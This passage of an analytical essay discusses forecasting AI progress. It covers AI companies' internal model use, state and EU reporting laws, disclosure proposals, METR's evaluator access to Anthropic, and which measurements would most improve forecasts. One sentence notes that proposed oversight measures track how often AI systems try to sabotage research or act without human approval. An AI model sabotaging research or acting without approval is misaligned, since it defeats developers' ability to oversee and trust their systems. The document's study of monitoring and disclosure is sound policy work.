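After six months, the two explanations differ by a month and a half of progress, which is less than the uncertainty in a leading model's score. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At Anthropic's old rate of about 15.7 points a year, that interval covers about five months of progress. It would probably take a year of new models to tell the two explanations apart, and the forecasts would differ a lot by then.

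Public data also include more than public models' scores. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 already listed a speed-up of at least 1.5. Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### Does adoption matter more than ability?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most of this attention is misplaced. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without resembling a separate species. On this view, how quickly people and organisations change limits AI's effects more than the ability of the best model does. For example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them.

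Adoption is easier to observe than peak ability, since outsiders can survey businesses and read company accounts, so it's a sensible starting point for forecasts about jobs or hospitals. But adoption can be fast. Revenue growing eightfold a year is faster than for almost any earlier technology, although revenue measures spending and not how much work has changed.

The approach works less well when a model can have large effects with few users. A survey of adoption would have missed Mythos Preview in its first weeks, when only about 50 outside organisations could use it.

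AI research is another such case. How fast AI changes it depends on adoption inside a few companies, which outsiders can't survey. Those companies may run their models on far more computing power than any customer does. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose figure of 10,000 times as much.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this objection. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says their framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. He adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards self-improvement. They believe the gap between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones is growing. In their first test, expert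 reviewers clearly rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents.

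## What reporting and access would improve the estimate?

Laws in California, New York and the European Union already require AI developers to report some information about the models they use internally. Legislators wrote these laws to prevent catastrophes, not to help forecasters, so the reports contain little about how good those models are or how fast they are improving. The public sees even less, because the most regular reports are confidential.

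### What the law requires now

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as they stood in January 2026. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and the RAISE Act in December. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers who sign it can comply with those rules. These laws are exceptions, since most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary in February 2026, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

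| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Mainly a high-level safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Main gaps | No register of developers | No protection for whistleblowers; covers only models with a link to New York | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |

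Both American laws require developers to review their safety assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". A company could run a model on its own research for months and still regard this as testing. The quarterly summaries leave out the data behind the assessments, and neither law gives regulators an independent way to check them.

The EU rules probably cover models that a company uses only internally, because the rules apply to systems a developer puts into service for its own use. The exemption for scientific research is narrow, and Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify for it.

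Models can also change a lot between reports. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March its abilities may be very different, but no update is due if the company judged each change minor. The EU code requires a new assessment when abilities change materially, but the developer decides what is material. Even an honest quarterly report soon goes out of date. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model's time horizon will be about 1.8 times the reported one when the next report is due.

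Regulators also need to know that a model exists before they can request information about it. This would limit the Department of Energy's powers under a federal bill introduced in September 2025, which would let it request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). New York's register solves part of this problem by listing the developers, but it does not list their internal models.

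### Which models count as internal?

Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making an AI system available *exclusively* within the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues object in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that this excludes many important models. They count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for *privileged tasks*, whether or not customers can use it too. Privileged tasks are those that shape the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining core systems.

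Under a strict reading, the exclusive definition stopped covering Claude Mythos Preview once Anthropic gave its partner organisations access, although the public still could not use the model. The definition also leaves out every released model that helps to write a company's code.

Forecasters need information about both released and unreleased models. Released models also speed up research, so the wider definition, which includes them, is the right one for estimating the AI-driven speed-up. Estimating the ability of the best unreleased model requires information about models that nobody outside the company has. Charnock and colleagues would discuss these separately as "unreleased models", but they expect the wider definition to cover them in practice, because a company is very likely to use such a model for privileged tasks. Neither definition would cover a finished model that staff have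 not yet started using.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer a separate document to a system card, because a system card comes out with a new model and may omit uses that have nothing to do with that model. They list 15 possible disclosures and give priority to four:

- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
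- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond
- what safeguards it has for internal models
- what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews

The abilities question is the most useful of these for forecasting, and the share of changes that people review would give some idea of how much of the work AI does. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking for the time horizons of the tasks that staff give to internal models, but made this a lower priority. That is reasonable if the aim is safety, but a forecaster would probably put it near the top, because OpenAI's and Google's figures of this kind are some of the best evidence of how AI performs on real work.

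### Measuring the automation of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what the effects are. It rates how feasible each measure is and how sensitive the results would be. Eight of the measures would help estimate the present state of AI.

| State quantity | Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
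|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of the best released and unreleased models | Scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Training compute | Compute used for each activity, including training, experiments and serving customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Algorithmic progress | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| AI-driven speed-up | Trials comparing AI alone, people alone and both together | Moderate | Low to moderate |
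| AI-driven speed-up | Staff surveys | High | Low |
| AI-driven speed-up | How researchers spend their time, tracked by software | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI-driven speed-up | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| AI-driven speed-up | Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |

The other six mostly concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research and which actions they can take without a person's approval.

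None of the measures directly shows how much AI is speeding up research. Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on compute for research and $2 billion on everything else, so compute is 75% of its research spending. If it doubles its compute to train larger models, that share rises to 86%, even if AI does no more of the research than before. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. If compute's share rises while researchers also spend less time writing code and more time checking AI's work, automation becomes a more likely explanation.

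A more serious limit is that AI could do almost all of the research while progress barely speeds up, because one remaining task still needs people. Automating that task could then speed up progress greatly while hardly changing the measures.

The breakdown of compute would help settle Tadepalli's argument about Anthropic's extra compute for experiments, but it is also among the most sensitive measures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures like these confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. But totals would hide the differences between companies, whose progress has not sped up at the same time.

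### Four ways of getting the information

Most of what outsiders know about internal models comes from documents that companies publish voluntarily. System cards can be very detailed, but the company decides what goes into them. Companies are probably more careful in documents for investors, who can sue over misleading statements. One such document is the stock market filing that Cotra quotes on Anthropic's acceleration threshold.

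Mandatory reports arrive on schedule and must include bad news, but they cover only what the law specifies. A *subpoena*, a legal order to hand over documents or testify, can obtain more. For example, one could have obtained the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. But whoever issues a subpoena needs some idea of what to look for, and a company can't hand over a measurement it never took, so subpoenas are better suited to investigating an incident than to keeping an estimate up to date.

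Outside evaluators can ask new questions when the first answers are puzzling. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". Lorica notes that the team did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors.

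Evaluators can also work to their own timetable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whole companies instead of single models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company has a new release. This is closer to a weather centre's regular cycle than a system card is.

### The terms of METR's access

METR's terms with Anthropic changed within a few weeks. For a review published on 20 October, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any text, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had agreed to the work before the new arrangement, and they relied on a single internal report. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

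For the assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, published on 5 November, Anthropic kept the right to redact material, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

The right to disclose redactions makes the published evidence easier to interpret. In the earlier example, a company with a true speed-up of 1.5 published only the three highest of ten measurements, and their average was 1.9. A reader who knows that these were the highest of ten can subtract about 0.4 and get close to the truth, instead of believing the 1.9. METR's table is less exact, because it describes kinds of evidence without giving the results, but it shows readers where to be less certain.

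A company's right to veto reviews is harder to allow for. If a company blocks a review, outsiders may never learn that it existed, and the reviews they do see will be more favourable on average than all those that evaluators wrote. There is no sign that Anthropic has blocked one.

### Objections to disclosure

The main objection is that disclosure would help rivals. Anthropic cites commercial sensitivity, especially for compute and training information, and the risk of misuse as reasons for sharing evidence with evaluators instead of the public. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally hard. Publishing evidence also lets independent scientists take part and lets outsiders judge the evaluators' work. But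 her argument is about the risk of losing control of AI. It is weaker for evidence about how to train models faster, and she accepts that evaluators will have to leave out some intellectual property.

Publishing results is less risky than publishing methods, because a benchmark score shows rivals that something is possible without showing them how to do it. Published results could still encourage rivals to race, and Charnock and colleagues worry that this could happen if a company reveals a big shift of compute towards internal research. They suggest publishing rough summaries and giving the details to regulators, or to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements.

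Delayed reports would help too. At the current rate of growth, a six-month-old time horizon is too low by a factor of about three, but forecasters could use a series of such figures to measure how fast time horizons had been growing and to check their earlier estimates.

Another objection is that every outsider with access to secrets is an extra target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that in March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. It had already described its precautions in *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026), which sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers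 working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions reduce the risk but do not remove it, which is a reason to have evaluators work on the developer's own computers where possible.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence because it runs on donations, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. Operational independence is harder, because developers provide the access and much of the model use that METR needs. METR has still published criticism, as in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. A legal right of access would protect evaluators better than a company's goodwill, since a company could not end the access after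 a critical review.

Mandatory disclosure could also discourage companies from measuring things that might make them look bad. Charnock and colleagues mention this risk for internal governance, and it applies equally to measuring the speed-up. Rules could reduce the risk by requiring companies to take certain measurements as well as report existing ones.

### Which observation would help most?

Weather centres credit each observation with the forecast error it removes, and a rough version of this is possible for AI. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how far the best unreleased model will have advanced beyond today's best public one, counted in months of progress at Anthropic's old pace. The forecaster is unsure about three things:

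- **The lead of unreleased models.** It is between two and six months, which at twice the old pace is 4 to 12 months of old progress.
- **The present pace.** It is between 1.3 and 3 times the old one.
- **The future pace.** It is equally likely to stay constant or to double steadily over two years.

If the ranges are 90% intervals and the errors are unrelated, measuring one of these perfectly would reduce the forecast error as follows.

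| Measured perfectly | Error in a six-month forecast | Error in a two-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 17.4 |
| Lead of unreleased models | 3.2 | 17.3 |
| Present pace | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Future pace | 3.9 | 12.6 |

*Typical error, in months of progress at the old pace.*

Knowing exactly how far ahead unreleased models are would barely improve the two-year forecast, although their lead gets a lot of attention. Knowing the present pace helps most in both cases. Knowing either the present or the future pace would cut the two-year error by about five months, but knowing both would cut it by 15, which is more than the two separate gains combined.

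The most useful single observation would be a dated monthly score for the best model that a developer's staff are using. Each score would show the current lead, and the series would show the present pace, much as successive satellite readings of moist air reveal the wind. The series would eventually show whether the pace was rising, though nobody can measure the future pace today. If each score were typically off by 1.3 months of progress and the errors were unrelated, six monthly scores would give the average pace to within about 0.3 months of progress per month. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5.

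In practice the errors would be related, because successive models would take the same tests. The newest models have also nearly solved many existing benchmarks, so the monthly tests would need harder tasks, preferably chosen by outsiders.

Scores on AI research tasks are the most useful observation and among the easiest to disclose, since Chan and colleagues rate them as low in sensitivity. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may leave out weak results, so a reporting rule would have to cover every model that staff use widely. The best addition would be the breakdown of compute, because a speed-up that depends on extra chips can continue only while the company keeps adding them. California and New York could collect the scores and the compute breakdown in the quarterly reports they already require, but forecasters would benefit only if the states published some of the figures.
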